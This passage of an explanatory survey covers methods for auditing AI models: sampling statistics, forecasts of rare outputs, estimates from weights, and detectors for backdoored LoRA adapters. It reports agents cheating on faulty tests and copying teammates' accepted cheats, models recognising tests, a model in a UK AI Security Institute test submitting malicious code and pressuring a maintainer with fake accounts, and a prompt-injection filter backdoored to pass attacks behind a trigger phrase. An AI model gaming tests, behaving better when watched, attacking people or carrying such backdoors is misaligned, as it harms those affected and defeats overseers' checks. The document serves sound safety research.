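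OpenAI recommends relying on evaluations that use its own settings, because these match ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. ARC Prize replied, according to the news site The Decoder, that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but its explanation of the low one is convincing. The standard set-up is suitable for comparing models under equal conditions, while OpenAI's settings give a better estimate of what a customer will get. To test a claim that a model can't do something dangerous, an auditor should use the most capable set-up available, because a basic one might greatly understate what the model can do.

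### Other agents

An agent's setting includes the agents it works with. In Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents solved programming problems with one faulty test each. Honest agents could submit a correct program that would fail that test, or they could report the problem. Agents cheated if they wrote code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions prohibited.

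When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file listing each teammate's earlier code and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated.

A further experiment showed that the cause was one sentence in the teams' instructions, which told agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence and an empty file, 30 of 68 cheated, although the sentence did not permit cheating. An auditor who summarised the two set-ups as "alone" and "in a team" would have wrongly attributed the cheating to teamwork.

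Teammates affected an agent's behaviour once there was a cheat to copy. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The network figures alone don't prove copying, because neighbouring agents may have had other things in common. The 94% result is more direct evidence.

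With rates like these, the overall cheating rate in a network depends on what share of the agents have a cheating neighbour. It is about 4% if 5% of them do, and 23% if half do. The share with a cheating neighbour depends on how the operator connects the agents and on what they have already done, so an auditor cannot work it out by testing one agent at a time.

### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

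Much smaller changes can also affect results. Kelly and colleagues' *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) is a benchmark of 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in 136 families of four similar prompts. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants.

Part of this fall comes from requiring several right answers in a row. A model that gets each answer right with probability 0.97, independently of the others, gets four in a row right 89% of the time and twenty in a row only 54%. The models were tested repeatedly on each family, so an average of 86% suggests that their mistakes are concentrated in relatively few families. Kelly and colleagues found the inconsistency concentrated in basic visual perception, where extra reasoning helped little.

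The 86% doesn't show whether a model gives varying answers to the same prompt or fails every time on a particular wording. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measures these separately. Sampling stability is how little a model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. Perturbation stability is how little they vary when a detail that should not matter changes, such as the wording or the order of the options. Poor sampling stability increases the term E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/(nk) in the variance formula for a sampled evaluation, and more runs reduce that term. Poor perturbation stability increases Var(p_i)/n, and only more prompts reduce that.

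In the experiment, a model chooses between a sure amount of 5 to 15 play-money tokens and a gamble with a 50% chance of paying 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. The model faces each of the eleven sure amounts 50 times. The researchers then estimate its certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which it is indifferent between the two options. A cautious model has a low certainty equivalent because it gives up the gamble for a small sure amount. A risk-neutral model has an estimated certainty equivalent of about 9.5 rather than 10, presumably because it prefers the gamble to 9 sure tokens but takes the sure amount at 10, when the two options are worth the same on average.

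The table shows how much the certainty equivalent varied, in tokens, so lower figures mean more stability. The first row gives a standard deviation, and the other rows give the largest difference between versions. For the rewrites and added sentences, the researchers used only the 80% of versions that varied least.

| What changes | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
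| Nothing (same prompt repeated; standard deviation) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Wording (37 rewrites) | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| An added irrelevant sentence (31 versions) | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of the options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure amounts shown together or separately | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

Claude Opus 5 is clearly the least stable of the four, although Mikaelson and colleagues at one point call it "more stable", which contradicts their measure. Some of its apparent sensitivity to wording may be noise. If each certainty equivalent has a standard deviation of 0.312, the middle 80% of a few dozen will span about 0.8 tokens even when wording has no effect. That is close to the figures for rewrites and added sentences. Noise is unlikely to explain the difference of 1.459, which is between only two conditions.

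OpenAI's models have become more stable and less cautious. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models increasingly calculate the gamble's expected value, which doesn't depend on how the question is worded. In support, they note that older models came closer to risk neutrality when the prompt made the calculation easier, by showing all the amounts together or asking for reasoning first.

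More realistic scenarios complicate this explanation. Models stayed cautious, and almost perfectly stable, when the prompt stated a mechanical consequence of a bad outcome, such as a bridge closing. They were less stable when the prompt left open whether to maximise a quantity or show restraint. The researchers tentatively conclude that a model is stable when the scenario lets it settle on one clear rule, whether or not that rule is to maximise expected value.

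### Stable answers that change with the stakes

A model whose behaviour barely changes when a prompt is reworded can still behave differently when the situation changes. Mikaelson and colleagues repeated the gamble in dollars, with expected values from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would accept a sure amount about 8% below the expected value. Over the same range, this discount grew from about 5% to 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. At the highest stakes, Sonnet would give up an even chance of $5 million or $15 million for a certain $7.6 million.

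Some models also chose differently depending on who received the tokens. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 tokens when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a person. Almost no rewording had changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's choices, but it was 0.39 tokens more cautious for a person than for itself, and another 0.67 more cautious when the person's tokens stood for money. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no difference in either case.

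These changes aren't necessarily faults, since greater caution with somebody else's money may be sensible, but they limit what an auditor can infer. An investor who tests a model with $1,000 and then gives it a retirement fund is relying on choices it made at much lower stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent, where risky behaviour could mean breaking rules rather than choosing a gamble.

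### The settings that a behavioural test covers

Behavioural tests are limited in a similar way, because they cover only the settings that the auditor tried. If the auditor could draw S settings at random from those met in use, the variation between settings would add a term to the variance of the average score:

Var(B_s)/S

Here B_s is the behavioural quantity in setting s. If B_s has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across settings, testing four settings leaves a standard error of at least 10 points in the estimated average, however many times the auditor runs each one. In practice the uncertainty is greater, because auditors cannot randomly sample settings that operators have not built yet.

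Auditors often create a setting to provoke a particular behaviour, and then need to check that the behaviour occurred. In Shin's study of trait-inducing prompts, a small auditing model had an AUROC of 0.804 for recognising which replies came from such a prompt, but only 0.690 for recognising which replies showed the trait. The prompt evidently left traces in the text other than the trait. A detector that looks good at finding bad behaviour may therefore be finding signs of the test set-up.

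### Models that recognise a test

Language models can pick up signs of a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether records of conversations and agent runs came from tests or from real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people.

Recognition matters if it changes behaviour. Let r be the chance that a model recognises a test, a its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and b its rate when it does not. The test will measure, on average,

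ra + (1 − r)b

If a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 2%. The rate in real use is 10%, provided the model never mistakes real use for a test. More runs of the same tests only give a more precise estimate of the 2%.

Auditors can study how the prompt and setting affect behaviour by replaying an incident with the details changed. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The test ran with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards, and the institute reported that no harm resulted. It described its replays of the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

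In some replays, the institute told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. This is evidence against the model attacking only because it treated the target as fictional, although it may not have treated the statement as true. When the institute separately asked the model about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. An auditor who only asked that question would often have got a reassuring answer from the same weights that produced the attacks.

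Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate could reflect better behaviour in general or better recognition of tests, and the rate alone can't show how much each contributed. Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with the other runs only partly separates these two explanations, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

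OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports an evaluation based on an earlier security incident. It tested whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. How far this large improvement carries over to ordinary work depends partly on whether GPT-6 Astra could tell that it was being tested, which we can't determine from the 0% score.

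Users' impressions are a weak check on such scores, but they can suggest settings to test. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker. But the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that it often drifts from what the user wanted and seems very good at producing what an AI grader would value. Mowshowitz is summarising users' experience rather than measuring a rate, and may be counting behaviour that Gray Swan does not score as cheating. An auditor could check this by running the model on users' real tasks, with no visible grader, and scoring the results by Gray Swan's definition.

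## Estimating rare behaviour from samples and from weights

A score of 0%, like GPT-6 Astra's on OpenAI's test of whether agents exceed their authorised target, doesn't mean the true rate is zero, even if the model never suspected it was being tested. The fewer the runs, the higher the true rate could be. Ruling out very rare behaviour by sampling alone takes an impractical number of runs, so researchers have tried to extrapolate from smaller samples and to calculate rates from the weights.

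### The rule of three

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never misbehaves is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of a clean record has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

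p ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule of three to surgeons who read about or have had a complication rate of zero. They credit the rule to Hanley and give it for n above 30. At n = 30, the rule gives an upper limit of 10%, and the exact equation gives 9.5%.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce 10,000 failures. To lower the limit to one expected failure in 10 million uses, an auditor needs 30 million trials without a failure. The true rate may well be zero, so the limit isn't an estimate of it, and 3,000 clean trials can't distinguish a rate of zero from one in a million.

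The trials have to be independent. Running 300 prompts ten times each gives 3,000 trials, but if the model always fails on some prompts and never on the others, the repeats add no information, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. A judge that misses failures also raises the limit. If it catches 80% of them, 3,000 independent trials with no detected failures give an upper limit of 0.1% for failures the judge would catch and 0.125% for all failures.

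The limit on the failure rate holds only for the distribution of prompts that the auditor sampled. Suppose a model fails on every prompt of one unusual kind, which makes up one in 100,000 prompts in the test distribution D. The failure rate under D is 0.001%, so a test of 3,000 prompts has a 97% chance of finding no failures, and the resulting limit of 0.1% is correct for D. But if this kind makes up 1% of the prompts users send, the model will fail 1% of the time, which is ten times the limit. Testing more prompts from D would usually lower the limit and make it more misleading, until the test included one of the unusual prompts.

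### Forecasting from near misses

A count of zero failures treats all harmless replies alike. Yet a prompt that would produce a harmful reply once in 200 attempts is much closer to a failure than one that would do so once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly by researchers at Anthropic, use these differences to predict failures that a small test has not produced. They call the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. The forecast has four steps:

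1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each prompt in the test.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring at least that high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert the score there back into a probability.

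The result is a forecast for the riskiest prompt among n. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, which predicts a tail of this shape for many but not all distributions.

In words, the formula says that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the tenth-highest probability is 10^−6 and the highest is 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, between the top 1% and the top 0.1%. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have one of 10^−1.78, or 1.7%. (The actual method fits all ten points rather than two.)

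Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a language model to write 100,000 requests for each substance. They made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 of these requests and compared them with the results on much larger sets. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. To save computation, in most tests they used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, which they could calculate from the model's output probabilities without sampling. The table compares the average error of their forecasts, in powers of ten, with that of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

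| What they forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output in 10,000 to 500,000 requests (forecast from 1,000) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Most forecasts in the first row were closer than that, with 72% within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The line underestimated the risk 34% of the time and the bell curve did so 72% of the time. Underestimates matter because they give a developer false confidence.

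The third row concerns a risk that no single prompt reveals. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained the key word. The average error for the riskiest prompt fell to 0.17 powers of ten, and 75% of forecasts were right about whether its elicitation probability would exceed 50%. The error is probably smaller partly because 100 samples per prompt can hardly measure a probability below 1%, which leaves less room for large errors. This version also took at least a million outputs for 10,000 prompts, so the method requires heavy sampling when an auditor can't see output probabilities.

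Like the rule of three, the method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. It also assumes that the ten riskiest test prompts already lie in the part of the tail that determines deployment risk. A model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase might show no sign of this on any other prompt, and the line would then be extrapolated from irrelevant data. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but that is hard to check.

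### Outputs too rare to sample

An auditor with access to a model's internals has more to extrapolate from. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several ways of using internals to estimate how often a small transformer would give a particular token the highest logit. The transformers had one, two or four layers, and the inputs were strings of random tokens from eight precisely defined distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or pieces of Python code.

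Each method could run the model 65,536 times. The target tokens had true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, so plain sampling would usually produce none of them. For any token that never appears in that many samples, the rule of three gives the same upper limit on its probability, about 1 in 22,000. To estimate the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. That gives only about four occurrences of the rarest tokens, so their estimated probabilities are uncertain by roughly half.

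Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the target more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the target follows one in a million inputs from D, and a gradient-guided search raises this to one in ten. If each successful input is 100,000 times as common in the search as in D, it counts as 1/100,000 of a success. The average is then 0.1 × 1/100,000, or one in a million, which is the rate under D.

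A third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each of the model's final activation vectors into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing the rest. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target.

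Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the decomposition. A simple bell-curve fit was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. Importance sampling, however, works only if the search finds inputs that produce the target. Wu and Hilton's counterexample is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Anyone who knows that the outputs are spread evenly can state the probability of a chosen hash, even though nobody can find an input that produces it.

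When a search finds nothing, its estimate is zero, and the loss function Wu and Hilton used to score estimates is infinite at zero. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that an auditor would not have these probabilities, and propose a loss that stays finite.

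They also add a method that reaches the rare event in stages. It starts with many activation vectors, keeps those closest to producing the target, replaces the others with slightly altered copies of the survivors, and repeats. If a tenth survive each round, nine rounds reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the decomposition could do better, because it tends to overestimate. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the decomposition for that reason.

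### Calculating an average without running the model

All these methods still run the model on inputs. The Alignment Research Center's larger aim is to use a model's weights and a description of D to calculate how often the model does something, without running it. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why this could be far more efficient than sampling. Suppose an analyst works out from a network's structure that it causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10^−18, which would take about 10^18 samples to estimate directly, but the analyst can estimate the three conditions separately with about 3 million samples.

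The organisation's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that every network has an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than its weights, that lets a calculation match the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of computing. The explanation can be far too complicated for a person to follow, because an algorithm will use it.

An estimate calculated from a network's weights must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose the known structure of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. The calculation from weights counts those 100 outputs as 1 and treats all the others as 0 unless there is an explanation of why the network returned 1. This caution is attractive for auditing a model that might behave differently in tests, but it means that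 test results can't change the estimate for other inputs without such an explanation.

One can calculate the average output of a single artificial neuron without samples. Let its output be relu(3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ then follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(9 + 16) = 5. For any bell curve centred on zero, the average of relu is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99. An estimate from 100 random inputs would have a standard error of about 0.29.

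Deeper layers are harder because the values that leave a relu no longer follow a bell curve. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by tracking cumulants from layer to layer. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and higher ones describe departures from the bell curve. Tracking more of them makes the estimate more accurate in a wide enough network, but takes more computation.

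They tested the method on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks without attention, with random weights. An MLP with a width of 256 and four hidden layers has about 330,000 weights. They estimated the network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve, and used the average over 17 billion samples as the true value. For the same amount of arithmetic, the best versions of the method had a squared error about 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling did. With two hidden layers the advantage was about 1,000 times, but with eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. The theory predicts that the advantage grows with the width of the network.

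The method did especially well on rare events. The researchers changed the network so that its average output was the probability of crossing a threshold, and they limited the method to about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network. If none of 5,695 sampled runs crossed the threshold, the upper limit on the probability would be 1 in 1,900. The method's relative error was below 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000, and it beat the alternatives down to probabilities almost 100 times smaller.

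These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the calculation often takes longer than sampling in practice, because the team did not seriously try to optimise the software.

### Proving a lower bound

An estimate can be wrong, so other researchers try to prove a bound. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. There are only 64⁴ (16.8 million) possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

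The researchers then looked for compact proofs, which need far less computation. They first worked out how the models solve the task. The attention head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to each number as to the one just below it, and copies what it attends to, so the models usually output the largest number.

One family of proofs uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. To certify the input 5, 20, 63, 8, a proof only needs to check inputs that end in 8 and contain only 63, 8 and one of the other two numbers. If the model is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original input. This cuts the number of cases from 64⁴ to roughly 64³, which gives the cubic proof its name. Shorter proofs check even fewer cases. Some replace the matrix that controls attention with its leading singular direction, whose singular value is about 600 times the next one, and use a worst-case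 bound for everything left out.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy (average over 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2^47, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic proof | 2^25, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best kind of shorter proof | 2^21, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| A cruder low-rank approximation | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

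The averaging trick helps when two terms in a proof depend on the same number. Suppose one term is y and the other is −y, for y between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate worst cases, 0 and −10, guarantees only that the sum is at least −10. Moving the predictable part of one term into the other before taking worst cases gives the correct bound of 0.

A random sample of 3,000 inputs would have estimated the accuracy to within about 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The cubic proof's bound is off by almost 5 points, but it is certain. For a claim such as "this model is right at least 95% of the time", certainty may matter more than a closer estimate.

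### Repeatable and about behaviour

Compact proofs and estimates calculated from the weights are as repeatable as a weight norm, but they are also about behaviour, because the calculation includes the input distribution D and the score g. Rescaling the weights without changing the outputs would not change the quantity they bound or estimate, although it might change the accuracy of a given approximation.

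Because the result assumes an input distribution D, it is relevant only to the extent that D resembles the inputs the model actually receives. The cubic proof does not rule out errors on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, so it would not protect an operator whose users sent mostly those inputs. Gross and colleagues say their approach extends easily to other distributions, but someone has to specify each one and redo the calculation.

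Wu and Hilton suggest choosing an input distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive in use. Even a model that behaves badly only when it believes it is no longer being tested would then have a nonzero probability of misbehaviour. The auditor would need to estimate that probability, which could be extremely small. If the bad behaviour requires one particular string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, a random ten-token string has a 1 in 10^50 chance of matching it. The auditor would also have to define bad behaviour strictly enough that the model could never meet the definition by accident.

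### The step to large trained models

The bounds weaken as models grow because small errors accumulate, and a proof has to allow for the worst combination of everything it leaves unexplained. A hundred unexplained terms that each add or subtract 0.01 at random would typically total about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't determine their signs must allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless.

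A better explanation helps, but until recently people had to find one by hand for each task. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), an early extension, studies networks that add numbers as on a clock face. It explains their MLP layer as a form of numerical integration, where an earlier analysis had listed the layer's output for every input. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports compact proofs for a large fraction of the networks it studied, which learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. Many of the networks without a useful bound did not fit the explanation. A failed proof can therefore reveal a gap in someone's understanding of a network that a plausible description in words might hide.

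*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes an attempt to automate the work on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a model with about 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. In principle, software can turn these features into a proof by bounding the error of the description layer by layer. If each layer can at most double the error it receives and adds 0.1 of its own, the bound is 0.1 after the first layer, 0.3 after the second, 0.7 after the third and 1.5 after the fourth. The team got informative bounds for single MLP layers but none for the whole model, and concluded in June 2026 that the procedure is not yet practical for large models.

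Wu, Lecomte and colleagues' calculation avoids the worst case by treating unexplained details as random, but it also relies on the weights being random. Training makes particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would need information about which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center hopes to supply this information as "advice" that software updates at each step of training. An auditor who receives only the finished weights might therefore lack the advice the method needs. By late 2025 the organisation had made progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained, but it had not solved even that case.

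Efforts to understand trained networks completely are also limited to small networks. According to the website 4o4 AI, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has released networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights as test cases, and the largest that its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 weights. The public contest ARC launched in 2026 to improve its estimates is still about random MLPs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes ARC's long-term plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

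Estimates for frontier models would also need a formula for the distribution of inputs. Such formulas exist for bell curves and independent random tokens, but not for the requests people send to a chatbot. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues list handling distributions known only through examples as an open problem. The behaviour also needs a formal definition. Wu and Hilton propose defining "writes buggy code" as a second model answering yes when asked whether the code has bugs. The calculation would then have to cover both models, and the second model's mistakes would affect the estimate.

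## Finding planted backdoors: tests of outputs and tests of weights

Researchers who plant backdoors themselves know which models have one, so they can check whether a test's results are correct. Backdoors are hard to find with either kind of test. A behavioural test misses the backdoor unless one of its prompts triggers it, while a test on the weights has to pick out a small change among all the harmless ones that training makes.

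### Two kinds of test on the same 34 adapters

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tried both output tests and weight tests on adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model. The adapters turn the model into a filter against prompt injection, which is text that tries to take control of an AI system by giving it instructions. The filter labels each incoming text "injection" or "benign".

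Lelle trained four clean adapters with different random seeds, and 30 more on data that also contained a few poisoned examples. These 30 learned to label an attack "benign" when it began with a trigger phrase, a citation of a numbered internet standard. The trigger's average success rate ranged from 31% to 94% across groups of adapters trained with the same number of poisoned examples.

Accuracy on 116 standard test texts, none of which contains the trigger, did not reveal the backdoors. The poisoned groups averaged 94.5% to 96.8% correct, and a clean adapter scored 95.7%.

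Lelle's behavioural test puts 21 prefixes in front of the 60 attacks in the test set and records how many attacks the filter labels "benign". The prefixes are the trigger, five similar citations from the same series of standards, five citations of other technical authorities, five strings of rare words and five claims of authority. The test scores each adapter on the average share of attacks let through over all prefixes, and on the gap between the most effective prefix and that average. In one poisoned adapter, the most effective prefix let through 53% of attacks and the average was 9%, a gap of 44 points, compared with about 2 points in a clean adapter.

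To test the weights, Lelle took the norm of the change an adapter makes to each of the 196 matrices it alters, then divided it by the square root of the matrix's number of entries to adjust for size. The score is the standard deviation of these 196 numbers, and computing it takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

| Test | AUROC | Poisoned adapters caught with no clean one flagged |
|---|---|---|
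| Prefixes including the trigger | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| Prefixes without the trigger but with similar citations | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| Prefixes with neither, scored by the gap | 0.908 | 25 of 30 |
| Prefixes with neither, scored by the average | 0.925 | 26 of 30 |
| Spread of the norms, from the weights | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |

An auditor would not know the trigger, but leaving it out of the prefixes made no difference as long as they included similar citations, because the poisoned adapters reacted to those too. When the prefixes included neither the trigger nor similar citations, the test missed some of the weaker backdoors, all from groups in which the trigger worked on 31% to 56% of attacks. Checking the spread of the norms caught every adapter that the prefixes had missed.

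In the test of weights, however, the lowest poisoned score was only 1% above the highest clean one. Lelle describes this margin as about ten times the spread among the clean adapters, but by the paper's figures it is about a third of that spread.

The separation is still very unlikely to be luck. If poisoning had no effect on a statistic, the four clean adapters would take the bottom four of 34 places about once in 46,000 times, and Lelle tried only 19 statistics. But with only four clean adapters, the false alarm rate is almost unknown. Lelle set each threshold at the highest score among those four, so none of them could raise a false alarm. A fifth clean adapter trained in the same way would have a 1 in 5 chance of scoring higher than the other four and raising one.

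Something like this seems to have happened with the prefixes. A clean adapter from a later experiment had a gap of 3.1 points, above the threshold of 2.5, although Lelle doesn't comment on this. Two mislabelled attacks out of 60 are enough to produce such a gap. The later experiment used 45 prefixes, which makes a high maximum somewhat more likely.

### The same tests on other models and triggers

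Lelle repeated the experiment on a larger Qwen model and a small Llama model. The table gives the AUROC of the original statistic (the spread of the norms) and of a closely related one (their average).

| Base model | Clean and poisoned adapters | Spread of the norms | Average norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 and 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 and 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

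On the larger Qwen model, the random seed affected the norms more than poisoning did. Poisoning raised the spread by about a quarter of the standard deviation among clean adapters, compared with four standard deviations on the small model. The best weight statistic reached an AUROC of 0.697 and caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one.

The perfect score on Llama is weak evidence, because a statistic unrelated to poisoning would perfectly separate three adapters from three others, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time. Lelle also had many statistics to choose from, and the one that had worked best on the small Qwen model failed.

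The prefix test transferred better to other models. With the thresholds from the small Qwen model, it correctly classified all seven adapters that Lelle tried on the larger Qwen model and all four on Llama. Only two of these 11 adapters were clean, though, and the prefixes again included citations similar to the trigger.

Lelle also trained adapters for the small Qwen model with a second, very different trigger. It worked on 67% to 90% of attacks, so the backdoors were not weak. But when the battery contained nothing like the new trigger, the three poisoned adapters had gaps of 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, compared with 2.9 for a clean one. The average share of attacks let through was a slightly better test, flagging two of the three.

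Lelle concludes that behavioural detection is the result that carries over to other models. That seems right for the thresholds, but an auditor also has to include a phrase close enough to the trigger, and the test provides no way to choose which phrases to try.

### Known and unseen attacks

Testing the weights does not require guessing the trigger. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector based on an idea similar to WeightWatch's, that a backdoor concentrates the weight change in a few singular directions.

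The detector looks at one layer. For the change to each of the layer's four attention matrices, it computes five numbers:

- the largest singular value;
- the norm;
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values;
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate;
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme.

The earlier example of a weight change had singular values of 20 and 5. The larger value is 20/25, or 80%, of their sum, and the entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50. Two equal singular values would give a share of 50% and an entropy of 0.69.

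A simple classifier, logistic regression, combines the 20 numbers into one score. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters per model. They tested each classifier on 50 new adapters of each kind, and each classified all 100 correctly.

For Llama, the weights sometimes even revealed the planted output. When 5% of training examples were poisoned, the leading singular direction in one matrix pointed towards the output word, which ranked about fifth among all tokens on average. At 1%, the word was usually not in the top 20.

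But training and testing used the same two kinds of trigger and the same proportions of poisoned examples, so the perfect scores show that the detector recognises familiar backdoors in new adapters. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors also recognise unfamiliar backdoors.

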